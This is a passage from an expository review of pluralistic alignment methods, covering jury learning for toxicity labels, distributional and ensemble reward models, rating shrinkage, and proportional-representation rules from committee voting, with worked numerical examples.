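and the comment counts as toxic if v is above 1. The table assumes that predicted ratings within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. An annotator is overruled if their own predicted rating falls on the other side of 1 from the verdict.

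| Seats, non-religious and religious | Expected score | Verdict | Juries that find it toxic | Non-religious annotators overruled | Religious annotators overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 0.93 | Not toxic | 32% | 21% | 88% |
| 7 and 5 | 1.02 | Toxic | 55% | 79% | 12% |

Moving one seat from the non-religious group to the religious group reverses the verdict and overrules most non-religious annotators, although their group still holds seven of the twelve seats. The five religious jurors outweigh the other seven because the jury averages ratings, and the religious jurors' ratings are further from the threshold. If jurors cast equal votes and each followed their group's average, the religious group would need seven seats to win. If two thirds of a platform's users are non-religious and users judge as the annotators do, the share of users who agree with the verdict falls from 56%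 to 44%.

Gordon and colleagues call the altered jury a counterfactual jury, meaning the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict. Their system finds the new allocation p* that minimises

$$\sum_k (p_k - p_k^*)^2,$$

subject to the seats still adding up to twelve and the score crossing the threshold. Because the formula squares the changes, moving two seats from one group to another costs 8, while moving one seat between each of two separate pairs of groups costs only 4. The search therefore prefers to spread a change over several groups.

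A counterfactual jury shows how much a verdict depends on the jury's composition, but a close verdict also depends on which jurors are drawn. With seats split seven to five, a new set of 100 juries would give the opposite verdict about 18% of the time.

### Seats and training weights

If the jury's composition is fixed and it averages ratings, each group's share of the seats is its weight. Religious annotators with five of the twelve seats have a weight of 41.7%. With enough data, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error under those weights would predict the same average of about 1.02. With either method, the verdict in the example changes once the religious group's weight passes 40%.

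With jury learning, a developer can reassign a seat from one group to another and see the new verdict at once, whereas changing training weights means training the model again. Juries can also differ from case to case. The system lists each juror's predicted vote, so an observer can see which groups a verdict overrules, which a single weighted score doesn't show.

Giving a small group more jury seats, like giving it more weight, raises its influence without making its average more precise, because the 100 juries fill that group's seats from the same few people.

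### What the moderators changed

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to allocate twelve jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. They excluded two responses that had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone", leaving 16. They compared these with the implicit jury, the average make-up of the people who had rated each comment in the dataset.

The implicit jury was 74% White. In the moderators' juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high, which works out to about nine of the twelve seats instead of three, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted. These juries aren't meant to match a population, and on a platform with mostly White users, they would give White jurors a much smaller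 share of seats than their share of users.

Jury learning predicted the ratings of the jurors the moderators chose with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier. On average, 13.6% of classifications changed between toxic and non-toxic. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, cites this figure as evidence that "truth" depends on who is invited to decide.

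The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the jury's composition, because it compares the new juries with a separate classifier. Jury learning predicts ratings more accurately than the classifier even when the composition stays the same. For comments with ten annotators, its error in predicting their average rating was 0.27, while the classifier's was 0.41. Some classifications would therefore have changed even if the composition had not. A cleaner test would run the jury model twice, once with the implicit jury's composition and once with the moderators' chosen composition.

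Gordon and colleagues report how many classifications changed, but not whether each change moved towards or away from what most annotators, or most White annotators, thought. The number of changes therefore doesn't measure how much the majority lost. A change can even bring the result closer to the majority's view if the ordinary classifier had misjudged it.

The results limit how far agreement with the verdicts could have fallen across all annotators. If a share q of annotators calls a comment toxic, two random annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and reversing the verdict changes the share who agree with it by at most |2q − 1|. Annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% on the rest. Average agreement with the verdict can therefore have fallen by at most √(1 − 2 × 0.464), or about 27 points, on the changed comments,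 and by at most about 3.6 points over all comments. White annotators alone could have lost more, and nobody has measured whether they did.

### From toxicity labels to responses

A reward model can use the same idea if each juror scores responses instead of rating comments. Freedman (2026) describes such a system in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. It builds on *LoRe* (2025), which resembles SharedRep-RLHF but represents each person, not each group, as a weighted mixture of shared reward functions. Unlike *LoRe*, Freedman's system allows negative weights, so that a juror can dislike a quality that others value. Adding a juror requires only a new set of weights, which the system estimates from that person's comparisons while the shared functions stay fixed.

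When a user sends a prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses. Each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user receives. Freedman combines rankings, whereas the toxicity juries average scores. The result doesn't depend on the scale of each juror's scores, but it also doesn't reflect how strongly jurors feel.

Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had weights for six moral concerns, such as equality, authority and purity. With 20 comparisons per juror, the estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way the true rewards did. Freedman then drew juries of 30, either from one century or equally from all three, and had them choose responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

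On gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite under plurality voting, where only first choices count. Under the Borda count, which gives points for every place in a ranking, they most often chose the 20th-century juries' favourite. On witchcraft, their usual choice under every rule was a response that the 16th- and 20th-century juries both favoured. The 21st-century jurors held a third of the seats, but the mixed juries' usual choice did not match that of a purely 21st-century jury under the same rule on any of the three questions.

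These three questions use invented voters, so they show the mechanism but not how often real groups would lose. Evidence from real people suggests individual models may add less than the simulations imply. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled preferences, and another had also learned a separate representation of each participant. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one. The experiment tested models that served one person at a time, not juries, but a jury of individual models can differ from a pooled model only as far as those models capture real differences between people.

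### Jurors who gave few labels

Predicting a juror's choices accurately depends on having that person's own past labels, and knowing their demographic group can't replace those. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict individual annotators' labels on five tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Information about which annotator gave a label helped far more than the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and adding those traits made little further difference. For annotators who were absent from the training data, models given either kind of information did no better than a model that saw only the text.

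Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. A version of the jury learning network was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which used the same collection of comments as Gordon and colleagues. This may be because only 40% of the annotators in the toxicity test had also appeared in training, compared with at least 85% in the other four datasets.

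Even small differences between groups matter when a jury averages many people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about the same text, and that two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. But averaging n people divides the variance of their individual differences by n and leaves the difference between groups intact. The average vote of many women is therefore a better guide to how women would vote than one woman's vote, which reveals little.

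Additional labels can come from new people or from people who have already given some. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a model's error for the whole population can exceed its error in training. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is tightest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn person. This helps a model learn what people in general care about, but it leaves each potential juror with only one label.

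Statisticians have an old remedy for sparse individual records, called shrinkage, which moves an uncertain personal estimate towards the population average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies it to reward models. People use rating scales differently, so the method estimates two numbers for each rater: a baseline, and how many rating points they add for each point of reward. Each estimate is then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{shrunk}} = \omega\,\hat\theta_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,\hat\theta_{\text{population}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}.$$

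Here τ² measures how much people's true baselines vary, and V measures the uncertainty in this person's own estimate. Suppose τ² is 100, single ratings have a noise variance of 400, and a rater's baseline, estimated from their own ratings alone, is 30 points below average. After four ratings, V is 400/4 = 100, so ω is one half and the method uses a baseline 15 points below average. After 20 ratings, it uses a baseline 25 points below average.

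Shrinkage reduced the error in predicting ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants by 8.58% compared with using one calibration for everyone. It began to help at about five ratings per person and made predictions worse at around three. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters and got worse for 28.1%. Raj warns that shrinkage moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, and recommends a separate check on minority raters.

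Shrinkage can cancel the effect of adding a seat for a group on the jury. In the example of the comment that mocks religion, the religious annotators might have so few labels that shrinkage moves their ratings halfway to the average of all annotators, from 1.6 to 1.27. Five religious jurors would then no longer be enough for the jury to rate the comment toxic. It would take eight, so the developer would have to move four seats instead of one to get the same verdict.

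Raj's method would not affect a jury that votes by ranking, because changing a rater's baseline, or stretching the scale without reversing it, does not change the order of responses. In the PRISM test, the share of pairs ordered correctly stayed at 68.34%. A jury like Freedman's would have to apply shrinkage to the jurors' mixture weights, which could change their rankings and would again pull jurors about whom little is known towards everyone else.

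Developers might fill jury seats that have little annotator data with a language model told to answer as a member of the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Naming a group in the prompt moved the predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, so jurors simulated this way would misstate minority views. The effect was strongest for offensiveness.

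### The power to choose the jury

The real annotators never see the case and can't object to the vote cast in their name. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* groups jury learning with methods that treat annotators as having authority to decide, but most of that authority belongs to whoever composes the jury. That person chooses which traits define a seat, how many seats each group gets, and when the composition changes. In Freedman's system, they also choose the voting rule and how the language model generates the candidate responses. The search for counterfactual juries is intended to expose fragile verdicts, but it would also help someone find the least conspicuous change to the jury that produces the verdict they want.

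Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group or, accidentally or deliberately, select racist jurors. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other compositions. They compare the resulting disputes to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has removed jurors on forbidden grounds such as race. Drawing jurors by lot (sortition) would stop whoever composes the jury from picking individuals, but someone would still have to set the quotas.

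Publishing a jury's composition helps most when outsiders can also see how it changes the verdicts. A platform could run its proposed jury and a population-weighted jury through the same model, then report for each group how often the two verdicts differ and which one the group's members would have preferred. Members of the majority could then see how much they would lose and dispute that figure before the jury takes effect.

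## Reward models that predict a distribution

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so it can show that a response divides people even if nobody knows who is on which side. This makes it usable with most preference datasets, which lack the labels traceable to particular people that developers need to model a jury.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

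*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed reward models that predict a distribution to deal with hidden context, the paper's term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. When developers pool comparisons anonymously, each annotator's identity becomes hidden context. If developers ask some annotators to favour helpful responses and others to favour harmless ones, then merge the data, the instructions also become hidden context.

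Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Ordinary training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary training ranks responses by their Borda score, or average chance of beating an alternative, if annotators compare every pair equally often. The proof rests on a condition that holds when the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum. For each response a,

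$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The right side is the expected number of wins when a is compared once with each alternative, and the left side is the number predicted from its score. Raising a's score raises the left side, so responses that win more often end up with higher scores. A student who badly needs to know about the grant therefore raises its score by no more than a mildly bored student lowers it.

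Ordinary training ranks responses by average reward if people's scores vary around the average in the same way for every response. It may not do so when some responses divide people more than others, as the grant does.

The Borda count can also favour a compromise that few people care for. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large type strongly prefers short ones, and a third type slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones rank first because they win 50.3% of their comparisons. The researchers found a similar case in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party.

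In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample that the researchers read closely, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most were not simple mistakes. Ordinary reward models scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses.

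### Three forms of distributional model

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups distributional reward models into three forms: mean and variance, score categories, and ensembles. Two example responses help show the differences. Response X scores +1 for 80% of people and −3 for the other 20%, while response Y scores 0.1 for everybody.

A mean-and-variance model describes each response by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. For X, the correct values are 0.2 and 1.6. The model predicts that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

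$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A categorical model instead fixes a list of possible scores and gives each a probability, so it can put 80% on +1 and 20% on −3. An ensemble consists of several ordinary reward models, each with a weight. Here it might have five equally weighted members, of which four score X at +1 and one scores it at −3.

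A bell curve fits X badly because nobody's score for X is near the mean. Even with the correct means and standard deviations, the formula predicts that 52% of people prefer X to Y, when 80% do. To reproduce the 80% without changing the standard deviations, training would have to put X's mean 1.35 points above Y's, when the true gap is 0.1.

Mean-and-variance and categorical models also treat the two scores in a comparison as if different people had given them. Suppose everyone scores response Z exactly 0.1 higher than response X, so everyone prefers Z. Even with the correct score distributions, the mean-and-variance model predicts that 52% prefer Z, and the categorical model predicts 84%. Training will distort the predicted spreads to fit the unanimous preference. An ensemble avoids this problem because each member scores both responses, and all five members would score Z higher.

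### Disagreement and the model's own uncertainty

A wide range of predicted scores can mean that people disagree about a response or that the model has too little data to judge it. More data reduces the model's uncertainty but not the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to capture disagreement and other hidden context, so the spread should remain even with unlimited data.

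Their main test used a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test measured the share of total variation in scores that came from differences between responses, and the rest was attributed to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The model had detected the mixed instructions without labels showing which one applied to each comparison. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for disagreement between people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their distributional models scored 0.16 higher than ordinary ones at telling pairs that divided people from pairs they agreed on.

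The spread of a predicted distribution can reflect the model's uncertainty as well as disagreement among annotators. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a distributional model choose the best of several answers to mathematics problems. When they set aside the 30% of problems on which the model's choice was least certain, the score rose from 50.8% to 57.0%. These problems have correct answers, so differences in taste can't explain much of that gain. In the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) likewise warn that a wide predicted distribution may reflect real disagreement or unsupported uncertainty.

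Many ensembles have this ambiguity too. Reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to differ where data are scarce, which need not be where people disagree. A developer who avoids responses with a wide spread may mean to protect people who object to them. But responses that a rarely sampled group likes may also have a wide spread because the training data contain few of them, so avoiding them could make that group worse off.

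### Choosing a response from a distribution

Predicting a distribution shifts influence between groups only once a developer applies a decision rule. A rule that picks the response with the highest mean gives users X, whose mean is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for Y. A rule that compares tenth percentiles picks Y, because its tenth percentile is 0.1 and X's is −3. The table shows how each rule changes people's rewards compared with giving everybody X.

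| Decision rule | What users receive | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest tenth percentile | Y | −0.9 | +3.1 | −0.10 |
| Draw a random person's favourite | X 80% of the time, Y 20% | −0.18 | +0.62 | −0.02 |
| Let each user choose | Their own favourite | 0 | +3.1 | +0.62 |

Since everyone gives Y the same score, the percentile rule picks X only if at least 90% of people score X higher. Any group of more than 10% can therefore block X, however mild its objection. If the minority scored X at 0.05 instead of −3, the rule would still pick Y, and each majority member would lose 0.9 while each minority member gained 0.05. If the minority scored X at −3 but made up only 8% of people, the rule would pick X even though each of them would lose 3.1.

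The percentile rule can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 80% of students are high-income and prefer a chatbot that omits the Pell Grant by 0.5 points, while the other 20% are low-income and prefer one that mentions it by 4. If omitting the grant scores zero for everyone, mentioning it scores −0.5 for the high-income students and +4 for the low-income students. The tenth percentile for mentioning it is then −0.5, so the rule omits the grant, even though mentioning it has the higher mean. If mentioning the grant scores zero instead, omitting it has a tenth percentile of −4, and the rule mentions the grant. The result changes even though every student's preferences stay the same. Shirali and colleagues found the same weakness in maximising the lowest reward. Both rules depend on a baseline for each person, which comparisons don't supply.

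Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a strict version, the first percentile, on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how well it predicted which answers to harmless prompts people found more helpful.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
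|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Distributional models did worse than the ordinary reward model when the researchers used only the mean, and better when they applied the percentile rule. The hidden context was the instruction annotators followed, so the experiment doesn't measure gains or losses for groups of people.

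In other tests, cautious rules had smaller effects. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score before choosing the best of up to 32 responses. That raised the average score on tasks with checkable answers from 57.64 to 57.80. In the example above, the same rule would give X a score of −0.44 and pick Y, so a negligible change on a benchmark doesn't imply a negligible change for users who disagree.

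### Matching the share of annotators

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set a standard for how well an ensemble represents disagreement. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of its reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who do. When 80% of annotators prefer X to Y, reward models with 80% of the total weight must rank X above Y. For an ensemble with reward models r_j and weights α_j, the predicted share is

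$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if reward model j prefers y₁ and as 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this share and the true one.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. Approximate calibration is easier. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward models needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many annotators there are. This is because if a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly drawn annotators, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models would therefore be enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

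Reward models can have a small average error and still leave out a small group. With 25 random draws, a group that makes up 4% of annotators has a 36% chance of getting no reward model. Ignoring a 5% group that unanimously disagrees with everyone else on a pair adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error.

A calibrated ensemble might include views that most people find unacceptable, so Halpern and colleagues want to be able to remove outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best single reward function does. They also proved that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and an outlier is one with more than five times the lowest possible rate of disagreement, outliers have at most a quarter of the weight, and the error after removing them is at most 0.0625.

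But an outlier can represent an ordinary minority. Suppose 90% of people agree on every pair and the other 10% always prefer the opposite. The majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time, and the minority's disagrees 90% of the time. The minority's reward function therefore counts as an outlier. Removing it leaves the group unrepresented in the ensemble but raises calibration error by only 0.01.

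To build an ensemble, the researchers train one reward model on the annotators' vote shares, train another on the remaining errors, adjust the weights and repeat. This requires several annotators for each pair but no record of who they were. They tested the method on four datasets with ensembles of up to eight models, all based on Llama-3-8B. In many cases, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, the annotators were themselves reward models.

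A single ranking is a weak baseline, however, because it counts as predicting a unanimous vote on every pair. On an 80–20 split, its squared error is at least 0.2², or 0.04. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives a probability for each choice, and it would have no error on that pair if it predicted 80%. The experiment shows that a few reward models can reproduce vote shares better than one fixed ranking, but not that they predict those shares better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would.

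In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) improved such predictions without an ensemble. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to separate the two responses' scores more when the judgments agreed more. An 8–2 split added a margin of 0.6, and a 5–5 split added none. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how a wider group would vote rose from 0.572 to 0.626. Even a score that correctly reflects a narrow majority still ranks the majority's choice first, and the researchers note that the method does not settle how to represent minority views fairly.

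With an ensemble, developers can train a policy for each reward model, then show users all the answers, let users choose a policy, or draw one at random according to its weight. Halpern and colleagues recommend random draws for creative work, and note that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested issues. If each policy always gives the response its reward model scores highest, a random draw produces the losses and gains in the third row of the table of decision rules. The majority loses a little on every disputed prompt, and the minority is still overruled most of the time.

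### Why comparisons don't reveal the spread

Decision rules that use the variance need a reliable estimate of it, but Fang and colleagues proved that pairwise comparisons don't determine the variance in a mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. A population with mild disagreements therefore produces the same data as one in which all the stakes are ten times higher.

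Under the model's assumptions, comparisons can still show that one response is more divisive than another. But when annotators' choices are partly random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a nearly even vote may mean either that annotators disagree or that they have no strong preference. Shirali and colleagues proved that with anonymous data, no method in a broad class that includes most practical methods can reliably estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person.

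Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding labels for single responses, which they call anchors. Each response gets one label for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and another for whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, the standard deviation and mean follow from

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

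With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of people rate a response above 0 and 50% rate it above 1, its mean rating is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If only 69% rate it above 0 and the share above 1 is still 50%, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 2.

In the experiments, though, the anchors came from other models, not people. The researchers took scores from an existing reward model or had a DeepSeek language model judge the responses, then converted the scores to labels. Each response received a single pair of labels, which can't show that people disagree about it. The anchors set a definite scale, but there is no evidence that it matches how strongly people feel.

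The method improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% as an ordinary reward model, 73.2% as a mean-and-variance model without anchors, and 80.4% with anchors from one of the DeepSeek judges. Part of the gain may come from the stronger model's judgments. On a second benchmark based on people's preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Using half the anchors lowered accuracy only slightly.

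Fang and colleagues also tried percentile rules for choosing among a language model's responses, and lower percentiles gave better results. But they measured quality with a separate reward model, which gives each response a single score for everybody. The result is evidence that caution prevents bad choices on average, but it doesn't show whether people with minority views were better off.

### Scores with several peaks

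An anchored bell curve still has only one peak, so it can't represent a response that most people like and a few hate. Categorical models can, but only using a fixed list of scores. Wang and colleagues instead adapted diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Their reward model starts with a random number and refines it step by step into a possible score for the response. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any number of clusters.

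They first checked whether annotators' ratings of the same response have several peaks. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings of 28.2% of responses formed separate clusters, and 24.3% of responses received both low and high ratings. Each response had only three to five annotators, so some of these gaps probably arose by chance.

The model predicted a distribution with several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more. It did so for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The trend is encouraging, but the model also predicted several peaks for more than a third of the responses on which annotators nearly agreed.

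Wang and colleagues then compared the predicted scores with the full set of human ratings for each response. For helpfulness, matching the ratings would require moving the predictions by 0.80 rating points on average, compared with 1.03 if the dataset's overall distribution were used for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the overall distribution by this measure but slightly worse by two others.

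The version in these tests learned from explicit ratings. Another version learned from comparisons alone, so the researchers had to invent target scores. In every comparison, they assigned +0.5 to the preferred response and −0.5 to the rejected one. If 80% of annotators preferred X to Y, the target for X would be +0.5 in 80% of the comparisons and −0.5 in the rest. The two peaks would show how the vote split, but the distance between them would be the same whether the minority disliked X slightly or intensely. The result of applying a percentile rule to these scores would therefore depend on how many annotators objected, but not on how much they stood to lose.

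### What stays hidden without annotator identity

Even a model that predicts every vote share correctly can't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose 20% of annotators object to the chosen response on each of ten prompts. They could be the same 20% every time, and then a fifth of the annotators never get what they want. Or the objectors could change from prompt to prompt, so that everyone loses on just two of the ten. The vote shares are identical in both cases, so a developer with anonymous data can't tell whether a cautious rule would help one neglected group or only redistribute small losses.

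Vote shares on pairs of responses don't determine which responses people like best. Suppose half the population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly, and b is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them a, c, b and half b, c, a, every pair still splits evenly, but b is the favourite of half the people and c is nobody's. An ensemble that matches either population is perfectly calibrated for both. If a developer draws a policy from the ensemble that matches the wrong population, half of the responses users receive will be ones that nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking annotators to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best of several.

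A model can also predict the whole population's choices accurately while being wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures correctly predicts that half the population chooses A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A developer who used it to tailor answers to the groups would serve both badly.

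Detecting such errors requires group labels on at least some test data, even if the reward model never uses them in training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that information about annotators' identities or types is often missing. An anonymous identifier for each annotator would show whether the same people lose repeatedly, but not what they have in common.

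## Proportional representation

Weighting annotators to match the population gives each group its share of influence on training, but not its share of the outcomes. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want another, a perfectly weighted reward model still ranks the majority's answer first, and users may never see the other one. Proportional representation requires that each group get its share of the outcomes. Voting theorists have studied its requirements and drawbacks mainly for elected committees, where a group's share is easy to count in seats.

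### Justified representation

In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and the k candidates with the most approvals fill the k seats. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, point out that if 51% of voters all approve the same k candidates and the other 49% approve only other candidates, the 49% elect nobody.

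Justified representation (JR) is a proposed minimum standard for electing a committee. With n voters and k seats, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one seat. JR requires that if a group of at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve someone on the committee. Extended justified representation (EJR) gives larger groups more. If a group of at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve ℓ or more members of the committee.

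Suppose ten voters elect a committee of five, so two voters are enough to deserve a seat. Six voters approve all the A candidates and four approve all the B candidates, and each side has at least five candidates.

| Committee | Standard met | Members each A voter approves | Members each B voter approves | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A | Neither | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 A, 1 B | JR | 4 | 1 | 28 |
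| 3 A, 2 B | JR and EJR | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 1 A, 4 B | JR | 1 | 4 | 22 |

JR guarantees the minority at least one seat, but it also accepts the last committee, in which the majority holds only one seat out of five. EJR entitles the six A voters to three seats and the four B voters to two, so the majority also has a reason to want the stronger standard.

Aziz and colleagues proved that proportional approval voting, a nineteenth-century rule, always provides EJR. For each voter, the first approved member adds 1 to the committee's score, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In the example, once the committee has three A members and one B member, another A member would add 6/4 = 1.5 points and another B member 4/2 = 2, so the last seat goes to B.

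### The price of justified representation

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Justified Representation*, measure how much total satisfaction a standard can cost. Satisfaction here means the number of committee members a voter approves. The price is the worst-case ratio

$$\text{price} = \sup_{\text{elections}} \frac{\text{highest total satisfaction of any committee}}{\text{highest total satisfaction of a committee that meets the standard}}.$$

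In the ten-voter example, the ratio is 30/28 (about 1.07) for JR and 30/26 (about 1.15) for EJR. The worst-case ratio grows with the number of committee seats, k. It is close to √k/2 for JR when the committee is large, and between √k/2 and 2 + √k for EJR. With 100 seats, meeting JR can therefore cut total satisfaction to about a fifth of the maximum.

This result comes from an election with 100 voters and 100 seats. Ten voters approve the same 100 candidates, and each of the other 90 approves one candidate whom nobody else supports. Filling every seat from the shared list gives 10 × 100 = 1,000 approvals. JR entitles every voter to a representative, so 90 seats go to the individual favourites and ten remain for the shared list, which gives 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 approvals.

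The losers in this example are a small, united group that would otherwise take all the seats. Each of its ten members falls from 100 approved representatives to ten, while 90 people go from none to one. A proportionality standard can therefore cause a large drop in total approval by reducing the representation of a few people who had far more than their share, without leaving most voters worse off.

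If the aim is instead to give as many voters as possible at least one representative, some committee always achieves that maximum and also provides JR. EJR can conflict with this aim. With 20 voters and ten seats, suppose ten voters share five favourites and each of the other ten has a separate favourite. EJR requires electing all five shared favourites, which leaves seats for the favourites of only five other voters, so 15 voters are represented. A committee with one shared favourite and nine individual ones would represent 19. Elkind and colleagues proved that the most voters any committee can represent is never more than 4/3 of the most that a committee satisfying EJR can represent.

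Typical losses seem much smaller than the worst case. Elkind and colleagues simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. Requiring justified representation (JR) reduced total satisfaction by about 4% when voters and candidates lay along a line, and by about 1.5% when they lay on a plane. It had no effect when each voter approved candidates independently at random. These figures are averages over artificial elections, and the simulations didn't measure losses under extended justified representation (EJR). *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, a 2025 paper on dividing public budgets, notes that a known committee rule already matches the best worst-case guarantee any proportional rule can give.

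### Several responses as seats

A language model usually gives one response to a prompt, and one response can't be divided among groups the way seats in a legislature can. Developers can still apply proportionality to several responses shown together, to many prompts over time, or to the probability of each response.

Showing several responses is closest to electing a committee. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that answers divisive questions, such as whether a country should have compulsory military service, by first simulating individual people's answers. Simulating everyone would be too slow, so the system selects a small number of people to simulate. The goal is for their answers to represent the whole population proportionally.

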